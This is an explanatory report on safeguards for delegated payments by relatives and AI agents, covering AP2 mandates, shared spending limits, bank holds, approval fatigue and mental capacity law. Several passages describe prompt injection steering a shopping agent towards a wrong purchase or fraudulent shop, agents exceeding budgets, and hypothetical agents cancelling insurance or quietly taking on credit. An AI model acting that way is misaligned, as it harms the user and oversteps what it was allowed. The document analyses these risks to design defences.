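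The two types of mandate are the checkout mandate, which covers the shop and the goods, and the payment mandate, which covers the money. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the AI agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one specific purchase.

Suppose Margaret wants a new kettle for no more than £40 and doesn't want to wait while the AI agent looks for one. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a process that would go like this:

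1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate naming three suitable kettles and two shops, and an open payment mandate with a £40 maximum.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her these conditions. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They name this particular agent, so another program can't use them.
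3. Margaret goes to bed. The agent finds one of the kettles for £34, and the shop sends it a signed record of the proposed sale.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that sale. Each contains a hash of the shop's record, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changes £34 to £340, the code no longer matches.
5. The company that holds Margaret's card details compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If £34 is within her limit, it issues a token for this purchase.
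6. The shop checks that it is on her list and that the kettle is too. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this sale, takes the money and sends a receipt.

The AI agent chooses the kettle but does not decide whether it meets Margaret's conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the other parties to check this with ordinary code, because "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". An instruction hidden on a web page might trick the agent into trying to buy a £900 laptop, but the shop's software would reject the purchase because Margaret's conditions specify a kettle.

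The protection is weaker at the first step, because the AI agent drafts the conditions. If a malicious page has already misled the agent, the draft might name a fraudulent shop. Margaret would have to notice this on the approval screen, which is guaranteed to show her the real terms, but she might not read them.

AP2 can also authorise regular payments. Its *Payment Mandate* includes settings for how often the agent may pay, how many times, and the total budget. Margaret could allow one payment a month to the gas company for a year, up to £1,000 in all. To enforce these limits, somebody has to keep track of earlier payments, because the signed mandate does not record how much of the budget the agent has used.

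The rule against using a mandate twice is less convincing. AP2 forbids an AI agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt has failed. This relies on the agent to follow the rule, even though the specification treats it as a potential attacker. If the agent sends the kettle mandate to both shops at the same moment, each shop's checks may pass, and Margaret gets two kettles. The company holding her card details could prevent this by recording each mandate it has seen and refusing the second request.

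Card networks are building something similar. American Banker mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay alongside Robinhood's products. Agent Pay lets approved AI agents make card payments. The network replaces the customer's card number with a token linked to a particular agent, so a thief who copies the token can't use it like an ordinary card number. Under AP2, the network can supply this token in step 5. Like a carers' card with David's name on it, the token gives the delegate a separate credential.

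### When several AI agents share a limit

Separate limits add up, so a bank that wants to cap total spending has to count every delegate's payments against one allowance. The card-rewards site Upgraded Points says Robinhood customers can create up to five virtual cards a day, and five cards with a monthly limit of $150 each would allow $750 of spending a month.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that AI agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. In its example, two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each is under the limit by its own count, but together they have spent 12. More careful checking by either agent wouldn't help, because neither can see the total.

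AI agents that share a spending limit can still exceed it if they check the remaining total at the same time. Suppose Margaret's two agents have £150 to spend on energy this month. One is about to pay a £90 gas bill and the other a £90 electricity bill. Both check with the bank before either pays, and both see £150 left. Both then pay, and the total is £180. People seldom make this mistake because they rarely pay two bills in the same fraction of a second, but programs working in parallel can easily do so.

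The solution is to reserve the money before paying. Hotels do this when they place a hold on a guest's card at check-in. Let *L* be the limit, *S* the amount already spent, *R* the amount reserved and *a* the new payment. The bank accepts the payment only if

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

and it adds *a* to the reserved amount in the same indivisible step. With a £150 limit, the gas payment reserves £90. When the electricity request arrives a millisecond later, the bank calculates 0 + 90 + 90 = £180 and refuses it.

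Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose this for companies' payments. In their example, an AI agent has $5,000 left of its monthly allowance when two requests for $4,000 arrive together. The system handles them one at a time, so it reserves $4,000 for the first and rejects the second. The authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, and their scenario is an illustration, not a test. But reservation is a long-established technique in banking and databases, so there is little reason to doubt it would work here.

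The difficult part is deciding when to release a reservation. If the gas company's computer doesn't reply, the bank may not know whether the £90 arrived. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes what happens if a system returns the money to the budget too soon. Another AI agent spends it, and then the first payment goes through. The bank should keep the £90 reserved until it knows the result. Margaret's electricity bill may then have to wait, but she won't go over her limit.

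Another option is to divide the allowance in advance. Each of Margaret's two AI agents could get £75, without keeping track of the other's spending. But then neither could pay a £90 bill, even though she had allowed £150 in total. A shared allowance makes better use of the money, but a divided one still works when the agents can't both reach the same system.

Software can also get the arithmetic wrong. *Concordat* (2026) presents a system that coordinates AI agents and divides the budget when one agent hands work to another. An earlier version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could give away minus £50 and end up with £50 more. It also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. The developers fixed both faults. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their budgets. It doesn't show how common such failures are, but they are common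 enough that the bank should enforce the limit itself rather than rely on the agent's software.

### What spending limits miss

Like an alert threshold, a cap does little against small thefts that continue for a long time, and the possible loss grows until somebody checks. If misuse goes unnoticed for a year, the formula gives a possible loss of £200 × (53 + 1) = £10,800, nearly all of her savings. A weekly limit is strong protection only when somebody regularly checks the spending.

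A cap also doesn't distinguish good purchases from bad ones, so a forged £140 gas bill can pass a £150 limit. Blackburn and colleagues concede that their system would not protect an authorised person who is deceived about an invoice. Small payments can also be part of large commitments. A phone contract at £30 a month looks like a £30 purchase to the bank but costs £720 over 24 months.

An AI agent can make serious mistakes without spending any money, and a spending limit won't prevent them. Suppose Margaret asks an agent to reduce her household bills and it cancels her home insurance. If a pipe bursts the next month, she may have to pay thousands of pounds for repairs. An agent should therefore need separate permission to cancel a policy or close an account, however low its spending limit is.

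A cap also doesn't protect the customer's privacy. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an AI agent that can trade in only one account can read the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who deposits $300 as an experiment may reveal details of $200,000 in retirement savings. The shopping agent, by contrast, can see only its own virtual card and what it has bought, so Robinhood evidently can restrict what an agent sees.

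### Margaret's washing machine

Suppose Margaret's washing machine breaks down, and she asks an AI agent with a £200 weekly limit to replace it by Friday. A suitable machine costs £320, or £18 a month for two years on credit. The agent accepts the credit. The machine arrives by Friday and each payment is far below £200, but Margaret will pay £432 in total.

A human helper might do the same, though David would probably ring his mother first. The AI agent could meet both its deadline and its spending limit by using credit, and nobody had told it that Margaret hates being in debt. A lower limit would only have made it more likely to use credit. Margaret needs a separate rule against borrowing, and the agent needs an instruction to check with her when it can't do a task within its limits.

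She could then approve this one purchase, or move £320 into a separate account that the agent can use for the washing machine. If the agent chose a fraudulent shop, she could lose the £320, but the agent would have no access to her other savings.

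## Second approvals, payment delays and trusted contacts

If an AI agent asks Margaret whether it may spend £320, her answer protects her only if she understands the question and nobody is misleading her. Families and banks guard against a bad answer by requiring a second person to agree or by delaying the payment.

### Joint attorneys and two-signature accounts

Margaret can appoint both David and his sister as her attorneys. If she appoints them jointly, they must agree on every decision. If she appoints them "jointly and severally", either can act alone. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 also lets her combine the two, for example by requiring both to agree to sell her house but letting either pay the gas bill. If she doesn't choose, English law treats the appointment as joint. Under the American Uniform Act, each attorney can act alone unless the document says otherwise.

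A joint appointment makes theft harder, because David would have to persuade or deceive his sister before he could pay himself £5,000. But if one of them is ill or away, the other can't act alone. If each is unavailable one day in ten, at random, joint attorneys would be unable to act on 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of days. Attorneys who can act separately would be unable to act only when both are unavailable, on 1% of days. If one joint attorney dies, the power ends unless Margaret named a replacement, and by then she may lack the capacity to make a new power.

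Clubs and small charities often have accounts that require two signatures. This works well online, where the bank holds a payment until a second person approves it. It works badly in shops, because a card machine accepts only one PIN. Many American banks' terms disclaim any duty to check paper cheques for the second signature. The arrangement also fails if the second signatory signs a book of blank cheques to save time.

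### Holding a suspicious payment

Delaying a payment gives someone time to stop it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, allows them to delay payments under its Rule 2165, which took effect on 5 February 2018 (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 17-11*). The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. If the firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a customer, or is about to, it may hold a withdrawal or a trade but isn't required to.

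A hold can last 15 business days at first, and up to 25 if the firm's own review supports the suspicion. If the firm has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court, it can extend the hold to 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Investigations can take longer. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which 53% of firms had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days. Of the respondents, 59% said those longer cases took an average of 51 to 100 business days.

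In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve its rules, to raise the maximum hold to 145 business days. It also proposed a "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any age when a firm reasonably believes there is fraud. A hold may cause a customer to miss an investment or resent the firm for keeping her from her own money, and FINRA concedes that it can't measure these harms.

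Evans and Patel (2024) explained in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* that a British bank could warn a customer about a likely fraud but generally had to carry out a valid instruction anyway. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the customer, according to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank must find those grounds by the end of the next business day, and an unusual payment isn't enough by itself.

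The bank can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the instruction, so an order given on Monday could wait until Friday. The bank must tell the customer why, make the payment as soon as it is satisfied that it should, and cover any interest or late-payment charges caused by the delay.

This power only partly suits AI agents. It would probably cover a bank transfer that an agent made after a prompt injection attack, because a criminal's dishonesty caused the transfer. It wouldn't cover an honest mistake, such as paying £920 for a £92 gas bill, because nobody has committed fraud. It also excludes card payments initiated through the shop, and Meta's Muse pays by card.

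The delay's permitted purpose is also narrow. The bank may use it to contact the customer, the police, the bank receiving the money or the company that started the payment. The FCA doesn't list relatives among these contacts.

### Whom the bank may ring

A trusted contact is a relative or friend whom the bank may call when it is worried about a customer. Under FINRA's Rule 4512, a brokerage firm must make reasonable efforts to get a trusted contact's name when a customer opens an account. American banks can choose whether to offer the service. CFPB's *Financial institutions can help prevent elder financial exploitation* describes how it might work, using the example of a customer called Lara.

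Lara names her adult daughter as her trusted contact and agrees in writing that the bank may call her. Later, Lara visits a branch to wire a large sum to a new friend overseas, which is unlike her. The teller asks some questions and alerts a supervisor, who talks to Lara about the payment. If they are still worried, staff can call the daughter, explain their concern and encourage her to intervene. The daughter might ask Lara questions that make her stop and think. She can't see the account or cancel the payment, and she may decline to get involved.

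Rule 4512 also limits what a brokerage firm may discuss with a trusted contact. The firm can disclose account information to address possible exploitation, and it can check the customer's contact details, her health and whether she has a guardian or attorney. The CFPB suggests that banks let customers tick the situations in which staff may call the contact. Customers should be able to withdraw consent or name someone else at any time.

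If staff suspect the trusted contact, they should tell that person nothing and turn to a second contact, the police or the local adult protection service. Margaret should therefore name somebody besides David if he also pays her bills.

In a 2024 survey of American investors cited by FINRA, 42% said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Among those without one, 81% didn't recall being asked and 49% were willing to name one. Firms could evidently sign up many more people by asking more clearly. In a study cited by the CFPB, people were more likely to name a trusted contact when the form included information on how common fraud is and on most people's support for the idea, and required a yes or no answer.

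Older people may put off naming a trusted contact. Deborah Royster of the CFPB, writing in Generations, describes interviews with a few people in their 60s, 70s and 80s. All of them liked the idea, but none would name a contact yet because they didn't feel they needed help. Royster suggests that they may fear losing their independence or being stigmatised. So few interviews offer only a hint, but they fit with Lee and colleagues' finding that some parents hid their needs from their children.

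### Matching the check to the stakes

All of these checks have a counterpart for AI agents. The user can confirm an action, a second person can approve it, or the system can impose a cooling-off period. Requiring all three for small, routine purchases would make the agent useless.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose matching the amount of oversight to features of the task, such as criticality (how severe the consequences of failure would be) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). Sending an email cannot be undone, so it needs stricter control than drafting one. They treat financial trades and database deletions the same way as sending an email.

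The check also has to come before the payment, because a later check is too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for concentrating human attention just before consequential actions that are hard to reverse.

Margaret's rules for an AI agent might look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | If it turns out to be a mistake | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the usual £92 gas bill | The gas company can refund it | None, within her monthly limit |
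| Buy a £34 kettle from a shop she knows | She can send it back | Margaret confirms |
| Cancel her home insurance | She may be uninsured when a pipe bursts | Margaret and David both approve |
| Send £2,000 to a new account | The money may be gone within minutes | David approves, or the payment waits a day |

Ranking these by price alone would put them in the wrong order, since cancelling the insurance costs nothing on the day. Somebody therefore has to classify actions by their consequences, and software makes mistakes at this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested an AI model that sorted software tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation where the user had banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in it.

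Tomašev and colleagues also want AI agents to recognise when a request is technically allowed but unclear enough to question, which they call "cognitive friction". This could have prompted a question about the credit agreement for Margaret's washing machine. But cognitive friction relies on the agent's judgement, which prompt injection can corrupt, so the bank should enforce the most important checks itself.

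### Approval fatigue

The obvious weakness of approvals is that people stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, and it used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Users approved 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove users were careless. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

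An automatic check run by a separate program blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it had made that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Even so, one in seven is a very low refusal rate for people who do this kind of work professionally.

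Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, users had approved a request they couldn't properly assess because it showed a technical command and not what the command would do to their files.

Yan studied people outside the software industry, whose position is closer to Margaret's. The 113 American participants supervised a simulated AI agent for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these unrequested actions.

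Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. It is unclear why they were more lenient, and no real money was at stake, but "ask" rules evidently give much weaker protection than they appear to.

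Past approvals are also a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the job. An AI agent that learned from Margaret's last 50 approvals might treat them as a sign of trust, when she had only tapped "yes" to stop the messages.

A little arithmetic shows why trivial requests do harm. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *d* the chance that the person asked will catch it. On average, the request saves

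*p* × *L* × *d*

Suppose one gas payment in 1,000 is wrong and costs £50 to put right, and Margaret would catch half of the errors (*d* = 50%). Asking her to approve each payment saves an average of 2.5p per payment. If one in 50 transfers of £2,000 to a new account is fraudulent, asking her saves an average of £20 per transfer. But frequent gas requests make her less attentive. If *d* fell to 17%, as it was early in Anthropic's sessions, asking her about a £2,000 transfer would save an average of £6.80, and at 5% it would save £2.

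### Fewer requests, in plain words, to somebody else

Defenders of approvals can reply that these experiments mostly tested badly designed ones. An approval request should be rare, show in plain words who gets the money and how much, and go to someone other than the person being deceived. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Plain wording has the most direct support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

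| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

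Better information clearly helped. The last improvement is less certain because the margin of error for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points included zero. Even with the best request, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, although they had volunteered to review them and had only 12 to judge.

The evidence on whether fewer approval requests help is mixed. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so people seem to engage more with larger decisions. But they may reject a plan simply because they want the program built differently. In Yan's study, a third group had an AI model handle the safe actions, which cut the requests from 18 to 10. This group approved 46% of the actions they hadn't asked for, no better than the 40% among people who saw every request. Ten requests in about 11 minutes is still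 a lot, and three a year might get much more attention, but neither study tested requests that infrequent.

None of these experiments tested approval by a second person. The case for it rests on reasoning, and it is strongest when a criminal is deceiving the user.

### A caller tells Margaret to say yes

Suppose a man rings Margaret and says he is from her bank's fraud department. He tells her that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move £2,000 to a "safe account" at once. He has her ask her AI agent to make the transfer and tells her to approve the message that will appear. The message shows the amount and the receiving account in large type. She reads it carefully and taps "yes".

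Rewording the approval request can't help much here, because Margaret knows what she is approving and is mistaken only about the reason for it. An automatic check of the agent's action against her instructions would show a match. If the bank becomes suspicious and phones her, the caller who deceived her may already have told her what to say.

David isn't on the phone with the caller. If the approval request goes to him, he sees that his mother wants to send £2,000 to an account she has never paid, and he can ring her. If her line is engaged, that is itself a warning. He will probably take the request seriously if he gets only a few a year, but not if he also has to approve her groceries.

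A day's delay works even when David is on a plane. The caller depends on urgency, and by the next morning Margaret may have mentioned the call to her neighbour Joan. But the caller can ring again, and some fraudsters keep a victim's trust for weeks. The delay is therefore much more useful if David gets a message when it starts.

The delay will sometimes hurt her. If her boiler fails in January and a new plumber wants £600 today, David could release the payment at once. If he doesn't answer, the bank could ask Margaret again after 24 hours and pay if she still wants to. That leaves the final decision with her while she has the capacity to make it, but a persistent fraudster may still succeed.

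Two loopholes would defeat the arrangement. The caller could tell Margaret to remove David as her second approver, so that change should wait a day and trigger a message to him. The caller could also tell her to bypass the AI agent and send the money from her banking app, so the bank has to apply the rule to every large payment to a new account, whoever starts it. When the new account belongs to David, the approval request should go to his sister.

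## When the account holder can no longer supervise

Requiring a second approver and a day's delay still leaves the final decision with Margaret, which makes sense only while she understands what she is agreeing to. Her dementia will probably get worse. At some point, somebody will have to decide whether her approval is still valid and, if it isn't, who may decide for her.

### A test for each decision

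The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has mental capacity. Anyone who thinks Margaret lacks it has to show that an impairment of her mind or brain probably leaves her unable to make a particular decision when it arises. The impairment may be lasting, as in dementia, or temporary, as with concussion or drunkenness.

The account holder is unable to make the decision if she cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice. She has to understand the likely consequences of each option, but she only has to remember them long enough to decide, and she can communicate by any means.

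Suppose a supplier offers Margaret gas at a fixed £95 a month, while her current tariff costs £92 but may rise in winter. If she can say which she prefers and give a reason that takes the risk into account, she has the capacity to choose, even if she forgets the conversation later that day.

The UK government's *Guidance for people wanting to manage a bank account for someone else* gives families a shorter definition of mental capacity, as the ability to "understand, remember and act upon appropriate information". It leaves out the ability to weigh information, which is often the hardest part to judge. A man in a manic episode may know the price of a sports car and the balance of his account, and still be unable to take the debt into account when deciding whether to buy it.

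The Act also forbids anyone to conclude that Margaret lacks capacity merely because her choice is unwise, or because of her age or appearance. Before anyone decides that she can't choose, they must take all practicable steps to help her do so, such as using large print or waiting for the time of day when she is most alert.

Testing the account holder's capacity separately for each decision preserves the choices she can still make. It is also awkward for a bank, because running a current account involves many small decisions and the clerk who meets her has no medical training. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, produced a *Mental Capacity, Mental Health and other Decision-Making Limitations Toolkit* to make banks' treatment of such customers more consistent. Lees still listed how banks should manage mental capacity as a problem for the industry to solve.

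### Powers that end, continue or begin with incapacity

Third-party mandates have the same main weakness as an ordinary power of attorney, which ends when the account holder loses capacity. Which?'s *Banking with dementia* explains that a customer can set up a mandate only while she has capacity, and according to UK government guidance, a mandate is not appropriate once she is losing the ability to make the relevant decisions. A mandate is Margaret's simplest arrangement with David, but it stops being suitable as she comes to depend on it.

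A durable power avoids this problem. Under the American Uniform Act, a power of attorney is durable unless the document says otherwise.

A springing power begins only when a stated event happens, usually the loss of capacity. It appeals to people who want to keep their affairs private and under their own control for as long as they can. An English lasting power for finances can also work this way, because the account holder chooses on the form whether her attorneys may act as soon as the document is registered or only once she lacks capacity. According to the form, the later start could make the power much less useful, since banks may ask the attorneys for proof of incapacity each time they use it.

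Proof of Margaret's incapacity is hard to get. Under the Uniform Act, she could name someone to decide whether her power of attorney has taken effect. If she names nobody, a doctor or psychologist must certify her incapacity in writing. She might refuse to see one. If she agrees, but the appointment takes three weeks to arrange and the letter takes another two, nobody has authority to pay her bills during those five weeks. The letter may say only that she "lacks capacity", without specifying for which decisions. A letter written in March is also weak evidence of her capacity to approve a payment in September.

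When NCCUSL drafted the Uniform Act, it made powers of attorney take effect immediately by default. It reasoned that if Margaret would trust someone with her money when she is helpless, she should be able to trust them with it now. In a survey of lawyers that informed the Act, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% said their clients preferred springing ones. Florida stopped recognising new springing powers in 2011.

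The argument is right about trust, but it overlooks people who will sign only a springing power. One practical compromise is for Margaret to sign an immediate power and leave it with her solicitor, with instructions about when to release it to David.

Even when a power of attorney takes effect immediately, the account provider needs to record who is in charge. Cambridge Building Society's *Third party access* describes registering a new attorney as "non-controlling" and lists a separate "controlling" status. A computer can handle two labels more easily than a test for every decision, but someone has to choose when the label changes.

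### Deciding for people and helping them decide

If Margaret loses capacity without having made a power of attorney, David has to apply to the Court of Protection to become her deputy. In the US, a court would appoint a guardian or conservator. Which? warns that the English process can be slow and costly. The UK government's *Mental capacity small payments scheme consultation response* reports complaints that the process was disproportionate for small sums. Parents of disabled young people were having trouble reaching savings that the state had helped set up when the young people were children. The government consulted on a simpler route for small payments but decided in 2023 not to introduce it. Its toolkit for parents, *Making financial decisions for young people who lack capacity*, explains how to get legal authority.

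Lawyers call this substituted decision-making, because one person's decision replaces another's. Its defenders point first to people who cannot form or express a choice at all, such as someone in a coma or in the last stage of dementia. Somebody will end up paying these people's bills, and the defenders would rather it were someone with legal duties, whom a court has chosen and can dismiss, than whichever relative holds the bank card. Under English law, a deputy's powers should also be as limited in scope and duration as is practicable, and he cannot make a decision that he has reason to believe the person can make herself.

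Supported decision-making leaves a decision with the person and helps them make it. Its defenders point out that almost everyone takes advice from people such as accountants, friends and spouses without losing the right to choose. They argue that a person with a disability should get more of this help instead of having someone else decide for them. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires governments to give them access to the support they need to use that capacity, and it specifically mentions their right to control their own financial affairs.

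In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said countries should replace substituted decision-making altogether. If serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, the committee said, her supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their view of her best interests. Suppose Margaret has given her church £20 a week for 40 years, but can no longer speak and now needs every pound for care. A deputy might stop the gifts for her own good, while a supporter following the committee would continue them unless there was reason to think she would have changed her mind.

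Not every country accepts the committee's reading. Australia and Canada joined the convention with a statement that they understood it to allow substituted decisions in some circumstances. Critics of the committee say that "best interpretation" is a kinder name for a substituted decision, and for someone in a coma they have a point, since another person still makes the payment. The two approaches differ much more for people like Margaret today, who can follow an explanation of her gas tariff but would struggle to find and compare the alternatives. Appointing someone to choose for her would take away a decision she could make with half an hour's help.

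Irish law has offered several levels of help with decisions since 2023, when a 2015 Act took effect. A decision-making assistant gathers information and explains it. A co-decision-maker makes certain decisions jointly with the person. A court appoints a representative to decide alone, but only when the lighter arrangements would not be enough.

British banks are working on a version for payments. The Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology (CFIT, 2026) announced in June that it was working with Project Nemo on a framework to let vulnerable customers make everyday payments themselves with a trusted third party involved. The Treasury backs the work. IT Brief UK's *CFIT launches coalition on supported payments for inclusion* (2026) reports that the work will start with adults who have a learning disability, and that CFIT thinks the framework could later suit people with dementia or fluctuating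 mental health conditions.

An AI agent could give some of this support. It can explain a tariff in plain words as many times as Margaret needs, and read it aloud. The Act requires people to help her make a decision before they judge that she can't, and a good explanation might let her make one she would otherwise not have understood. But whoever explains a choice also influences it. If a supplier pays the agent's maker a commission, the agent may steer Margaret towards a dearer tariff while she believes the choice was her own.

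### Binding oneself in advance

Mental capacity can also come and go, as it does for some people with bipolar disorder. A lasting power of attorney suits them badly because, as the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute notes, it offers a more permanent kind of help.

One response is an advance choice document, in which a psychiatric patient writes down, while well, how she wants to be treated during a crisis. The Mental Health Act 2025 provides for these documents in England and Wales. A stronger form is the self-binding directive, which asks others to follow the patient's instructions even if she objects when she is ill. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the sailor who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Gergel and colleagues surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain in 2021, and 82% endorsed self-binding directives for their own treatment,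 most often because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The survey did not cover control of money, where the possible abuses are different.

Financial versions already exist. Someone who signs up to Gamstop, a British scheme that shuts people out of online betting, chooses a period of six months, one year or five years and cannot end it early. Many banks' gambling blocks take a day or more to switch off. There is much less for spending in general. Only one firm in the institute's review gives a helper partial control, and it lets the helper block or limit certain types of payment.

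Tom, an invented account holder, is 34 and has bipolar disorder. While well, he tells his bank to hold any payment above £300 for 48 hours and to message his sister when it does. Later, he tries to buy a £7,000 motorbike at 3 a.m. The bank holds the payment, and his sister rings him that morning.

One objection is that Tom is still an adult when he wants the motorbike, and it isn't obvious why his decision last year should override what he wants now. The 48-hour hold largely avoids this dispute because it applies whether he is ill or well. Nobody has to diagnose him first, and if he still wants the motorbike on the third day, he can buy it. But a manic episode can last for weeks, so he may still be ill when the hold ends. A rule that let his sister refuse the payment "only while I am unwell" would protect him for longer, but it has the same problem as the springing power: somebody has to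 say that he is unwell, and he will probably disagree.

On 5 November 2026 UK Finance announced initiatives to improve banking for people who face barriers to managing their money, including those with limited or fluctuating capacity. Bolwig's *Mental capacity and financial independence* (2026) considers what the initiatives mean for financial advisers, who have to support a client's independence while protecting her from exploitation. UK Finance's *Inclusive Design Challenge 2026* (2026) invited charities and other organisations to describe where banking fails their members and promised a plan of action before the end of the year. The association also has a working group on third-party access and mental capacity, whose chair received Pearl's *Briefing Note on Support with Decision-Making*.

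Tom's case suggests that any scheme for fluctuating capacity should let the account holder set the rule up from a phone while well, know exactly what will switch it on, and get full control back without going to court. A scheme that treats Tom as either capable or incapable would suit him no better than a lasting power does.

### Five states of a user

Software permission systems are mostly designed as if the user will stay well. They check that the user approved the AI agent and that its token is still valid, and they depend on the user to notice if something goes wrong. If Margaret approves an agent in January and has a stroke in March, the agent can still pass both checks in April, even if she can no longer supervise it.

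Bucci, Caballero and Karp try to fill this gap in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*. It is a companion to Bucci and Lu's report on delegated authority, also for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The threat model is an editor's draft, not an adopted standard.

Bucci and colleagues argue that delegated authority has a flaw known in computer security as "time-of-check to time-of-use", in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. Like Surapani and colleagues, they want a system to check authority whenever the AI agent acts. They want this check to include "subject agency state", their term for how far the person behind the permission can still authorise, redirect, revoke or confirm what the agent is doing.

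| State | What it means | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The user is present, coherent and reachable | Follow her current instructions and accept new permissions |
| Temporarily unavailable | She is away for an expected, limited time | Carry on under her earlier instructions |
| Impaired | She is present but not fully able to confirm or change her instructions | Only what she approved in advance for this state; new instructions wait |
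| Unresponsive | Nobody can reach her | Carry forward her earlier instructions while authority passes to the person she chose |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified person has determined that she will not recover capacity | Act under that chosen person's authority, guided by the wishes she recorded |

Suppose Margaret, while well, authorizes her AI agent to keep paying for gas and electricity if she becomes impaired. A year later, she starts approving payments and then denying an hour later that she approved them, so the system changes her status to "impaired". The agent still pays the £92 gas bill, but when she asks it to buy a £900 exercise bike, the request is put on hold. An ordinary permission system with a high enough limit would have allowed the purchase because her login was valid.

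The draft in effect applies self-binding to software. Wishes that Margaret recorded while well would override instructions she gave while impaired, just as Tom's rule prevails at 3 a.m. The draft also applies the check to every person in the chain. If David instructs the AI agent for his mother and then falls seriously ill, the agent should not keep treating his old instructions as though he were still supervising it.

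### Who decides that Margaret is impaired

Under the draft, the system would work out her state from whether she is present, how she responds, and how far her behaviour departs from its usual pattern. Bucci and colleagues say that working implementations have derived such a signal in real time. They leave open who should have the authority to judge a person's state.

That gap matters most in the "unresponsive" state. Authority would pass to Margaret's chosen attorney once the system determined that her advance conditions had been met, without a human decision at that moment. This is a springing power with a computer in place of the doctor. It would remove the five-week wait for a certificate, but it would also make it easy for a dishonest attorney to take over. For example, David could make his mother look unresponsive by hiding her phone for long enough.

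Each obvious candidate to judge whether the account holder can still supervise has a drawback. The company running the AI agent has the most data but no medical training. The bank may be too cautious because it fears having to give refunds. David knows her best but may want her money. A doctor is independent but slow. It would be sensible to let software delay an action and ask for help, but allow only a person with legal authority to transfer control.

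The draft also fits poorly with the legal test. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that capacity varies from one kind of decision to another, yet each of their states describes the whole person. If Margaret is too confused to remortgage her house, she may still be able to choose a kettle, but a system that gave her a general "impaired" label would hold both requests. Unusual behaviour is also a poor substitute for the legal test, because people behave unusually when they are bereaved, in love or on holiday. Under the Act, even a foolish decision does not prove incapacity.

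The same check can miss a fraud victim. When the fake bank official talked Margaret into sending £2,000, she was present, coherent and reachable, so the system would have placed her in the "normal" state.

### The price of watching for decline

To detect a change, the system needs a record of how Margaret usually behaves. That might include when she wakes, how quickly she types, how often she repeats a question and whom she pays. The company could learn that she was declining before her doctor or her son did. A lender or an insurer would find that information valuable, and she might never know it existed.

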